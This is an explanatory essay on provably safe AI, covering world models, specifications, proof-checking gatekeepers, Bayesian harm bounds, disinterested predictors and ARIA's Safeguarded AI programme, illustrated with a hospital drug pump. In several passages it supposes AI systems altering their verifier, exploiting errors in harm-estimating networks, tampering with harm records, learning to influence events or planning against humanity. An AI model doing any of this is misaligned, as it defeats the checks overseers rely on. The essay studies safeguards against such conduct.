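| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
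| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where a search can also measure how much it has left uncovered. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, according to the world model. The drip has a level 9 verifier, but its world model and specification are at level 3 at best. A better verifier would not make up for a poor world model, because it calculates every bound from that model.

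### Why no program can check every other program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a verifier that could decide whether any given program is safe. It states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "delete". Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "delete". The second program prints the word only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If a checker could tell whether any program finishes, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts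 that it will finish and stops if the checker predicts that it won't.

The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Suppose the last step of the drip's software replaces any increase above 8 units with 8. The software can then never order an increase of more than 8 units, however complicated the earlier steps are, as long as they cannot skip or alter the last one. A checker can also accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. It will reject some safe programs, but it doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe.

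Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, favours this approach. The AI has to supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple "gatekeeper" checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the check.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a frozen model with a finite set of inputs, because a tester could in principle try them all. But if the sepsis alarm took 20 measurements with 100 possible values each, there would be 10^40 combinations, too many to test. For a system that can rewrite itself into any program, the theorem rules out a general method for deciding in advance whether it will stay safe. Designers have to restrict what the system can become, or require a new safety proof for each version.

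### Is the proof about the patient?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that any proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself" but only about simplified descriptions of it. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that certain bugs would not make its landing software fail, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

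Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. The drip's model likewise predicts only that each unit will add between 2 and 6 points, not exactly how strongly this patient will respond. It therefore doesn't need complete data about the patient's body, a requirement Dickson had considered an obstacle.

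A proof can therefore be useful without an exact model, but someone still has to know that the range is wide enough. Suppose patients on a new heart drug respond by 15 points per unit. A 5-unit increase would then take the reading from 100 to between 167 and 183, well above the limit, even though the verifier made no mistake. The hospital could widen the range to between 2 and 15 points per unit, but the largest increase the verifier could approve would then fall from 8 units to 3, which might add only 6 points in a patient who responds weakly. A wider range makes the guarantee more likely to hold but the treatment less useful, and choosing the right width requires data about patients.

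Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Ammann denies this and distinguishes several kinds of proof. One kind shows that something never happens, such as two subsystems running at the same time. Another puts a limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component will overheat. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. Ammann seems to be right about the 0% claim, since the definition in the 2024 proposal explicitly allows bounds on probabilities. But a guarantee that permits some failures leaves residual harm, and the hospital still has to judge whether that harm is tolerable.

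Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more general argument that good enough models are possible. To carry out a complicated plan against humanity, an AI would have to predict the world reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for people to model too. The argument has some force for deliberate plans, though the AI's own model might be unreadable to people. It doesn't work for accidents, because software can do harm without predicting anything, as the faulty software that cost Knight Capital over $460 million did.

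### Moving the difficulty

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who maintains a widely used testing tool, makes the related objection that proving an AI safe relative to a world model and a specification leaves the problem unsolved. The developer has "just moved it around a bit" and now has to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong.

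Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a doctor can look at the drip's model and ask where "2 to 6 points" came from, whereas nobody can find the equivalent assumption among the weights of a neural network. But an explicit assumption can still be false.

The specification raises the same problem. A patient on the drip could have normal blood pressure and still lose a finger, because high doses of such drugs can cut off the blood supply to the hands. The verifier would approve every step, since the specification covers only blood pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a stand-in for harm can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. Ammann suggests listing forbidden states instead of specifying everything people value, and using other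 AI systems to search for cases missing from the list. This should find many gaps, but nobody can prove that it will find them all. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has argued that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance, which Ammann's reply does not provide.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows when it helps to move a difficult judgement out of the proof. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, which would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that a safety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. An engineer could plausibly prove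 that. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and a researcher with a useful new sequence would have to wait for approval.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for current proof tools. Ammann largely agrees, but says the proposal requires proofs about the effects of an AI's outputs, not about its weights. The approach therefore works only where people can model those effects. Ammann considers it suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. So it offers little protection against flattery or bad advice that users are grateful for.

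In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates limit the approach to well-understood, closed settings when discussing whether it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it matters. This is a fair criticism of at least some of the claims. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is less convincing, because a guarantee that rests on assumptions gives the operator a reason to check whether they still hold.

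### Guarantees that last ten minutes

Dickson expects any guarantee about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful. A system can run for a limited time and then switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With a reliable backup controller, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two, so the verifier for the drip does not have to predict a patient's blood pressure tomorrow.

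Short periods make each proof easier, but errors in the model still add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe according to the model stays safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

A day has 144 ten-minute steps. If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee for one step is 99.9%, but for a whole day it is only about 87%. A daily guarantee of 99.9% would require ε to be about seven in a million, and the hospital would have trouble showing from its records that ε is that small.

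Monitoring can improve on this because some errors become visible before they do harm. The model predicted a reading of at most 138 after the 5-unit increase. If the reading passes 138, the model must be wrong, and the pump can reduce the dose before the reading reaches 160. But the readings would not reveal damage to the patient's fingers.

Whether a proof still holds after an update depends on which part changes. If the AI that proposes doses changes, the verifier checks each new proposal and the proof method still applies. But the AI must not be able to alter the verifier, and an AI that learns to propose the largest permitted dose would make any error in the world model more dangerous. If the patients change, the proofs may no longer apply to them, even if the software has not changed. If the world model learns from new patients, an action that was provably safe last week may not be this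 week. It is more worrying that an action that was not provably safe may become so, because a few misleading records could narrow the range and allow larger doses.

Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to one system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. With such a signature, a hospital could at least detect any change to its software since the safety proof.

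### Bounding the chance of harm

The drip's verifier treats a response of 2 points per unit the same as one of 6, even if doctors have good reason to expect 3. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest weighing the possibilities by how well they explain the data. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that member, while always following the most pessimistic member would let one implausible theory block everything.

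Suppose there are four theories about how a patient will respond to a proposed dose, and each was equally likely before any data came in:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% |
| B | 15% | 1% |
| C | 4% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is 2.3%. If the hospital blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, this one would go ahead. But if C is true, the patient faces a 30% chance of harm.

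For observations that are independent and come from one unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the highest product of probability and harm, which here is C. They prove that after enough data, this theory's estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance. They don't show how much data is enough, and a hospital's patients change, so its data don't come from one unchanging source.

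Their second method allows for change. It keeps a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the probabilities of all likelier theories),

and uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. If the true theory is one of the candidates, and α is less than δ times its initial probability, the true chance of harm stays at or below this estimate at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.

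Like the betting test that monitors harm, the proof relies on a number that doesn't rise on average. Here that number is 1 divided by the true theory's probability. The chance that this probability ever falls below 5% of its starting value is therefore at most 5%. Unless that happens, the true theory stays in the set if α is small enough.

In the example, each theory started at 25%, so 95% confidence requires an α below 1.25%. If the hospital sets α at 1.2%, the method drops D and the estimate is 30%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.25%, so D stays in and the estimate rises to 90%. With a million equally likely theories at the start, 95% confidence would require an α below one in 20 million, and some of the remaining theories would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

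Bengio and colleagues saw this excessive caution in an experiment where an agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards for up to 25 turns. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the run. With a low α, the safeguard rejected almost every choice, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few choices and explosions were frequent. At middling values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a safeguard given the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk would carry a total risk of 93%.

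The method can help with harms that go unreported. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm explain them equally well, so a sufficiently small α keeps both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about real harm, the safeguard can block the first attempt to do so.

Neural networks would have to approximate these probabilities, since the exact calculations are too large. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might then learn to exploit the networks' errors. They also list excessive caution as an open problem.

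### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A neural network that estimates the chance of harm might itself be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability of this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including statements about an action's effects, and a separate program would use those estimates to block actions.

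The proposal is to train a predictor so that it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The training data would separate facts from claims, so that "somebody wrote that the drug is safe" doesn't count as "the drug is safe". The predictor would learn to explain a fixed set of data, and it would get no reward for what happened after people used its predictions.

Consider all the predictors that training could produce, grouped by how well they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

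probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. A hospital that retrained every week would take that risk 52 times a year, so its yearly risk could be as high as about one in 19,000.

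The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 risky moments for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R. They expect C to be small because the training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors.

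The theorem doesn't cover most of the harm a hospital worries about. It excludes misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as missing sepsis in a child because the training records were all from adults. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for even an ideal predictor to recognise the danger. The analysis also assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, which isn't true of a sepsis alarm.

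The training rule would also restrict learning from use. Developers could add observations made after release to a larger data set for a later training run, but they could not choose between versions by comparing what happened after people used them. That would rule out Cursor's live rewards, and it would also stop a hospital from keeping whichever version of an alarm led to fewer deaths. The designers give up a good deal of useful feedback to avoid training a predictor that learns to influence events. This is probably reasonable for a component that judges other systems, but less so for the sepsis alarm itself.

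### When proofs become cheap

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put the guaranteed-safety idea into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

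Both parts of the plan have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that ARIA would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its tools, because general AI was improving faster than expected. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) set out the new plan, which moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

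That goal is narrower but more achievable. Proofs about software avoid much of Dickson's objection because a program is already a mathematical object. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which proved components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was labour, since verifying seL4 took 20 person-years.

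In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to remove this obstacle. Language models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can try again. Ammann reported in 2025 that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for computer-checked mathematical proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought any AI able to do the harder work of modelling and specification would already be too dangerous. AI does now help with proofs, as Dickson expected, but miniF2F doesn't test the claim about modelling and specification, because its problems don't require a model of a patient or a city.

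Proofs that took less labour would matter a great deal for software that keeps changing. If each proof took 20 person-years, proving 52 weekly releases from scratch would take 1,040 person-years a year. If AI did most of this work, a developer could require a new proof for every release. Users may not notice security holes in AI-written code in time to complain, but a proof checker could reject the code before anyone ran it, provided the specification covered that kind of hole.

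The proofs still cover only what somebody chose to specify. Suppose an AI proves that the pump's software cannot crash with a memory error, as long as the input doesn't exceed a set size. This wouldn't show that the software computes the right dose, or that it is safe with larger inputs. ARIA seems to recognise such limits. According to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA is funding teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions, and a separate team will attack each system.

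As AI takes over the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. An AI could help draft those too, but a system proven to meet a flawed specification may look more trustworthy than one with no proof. If proofs took little work, engineers at the hospital could prove after every software update that the pump never exceeds the dose the verifier approved. Doctors would still need patient data to know whether each unit adds only 2 to 6 points.
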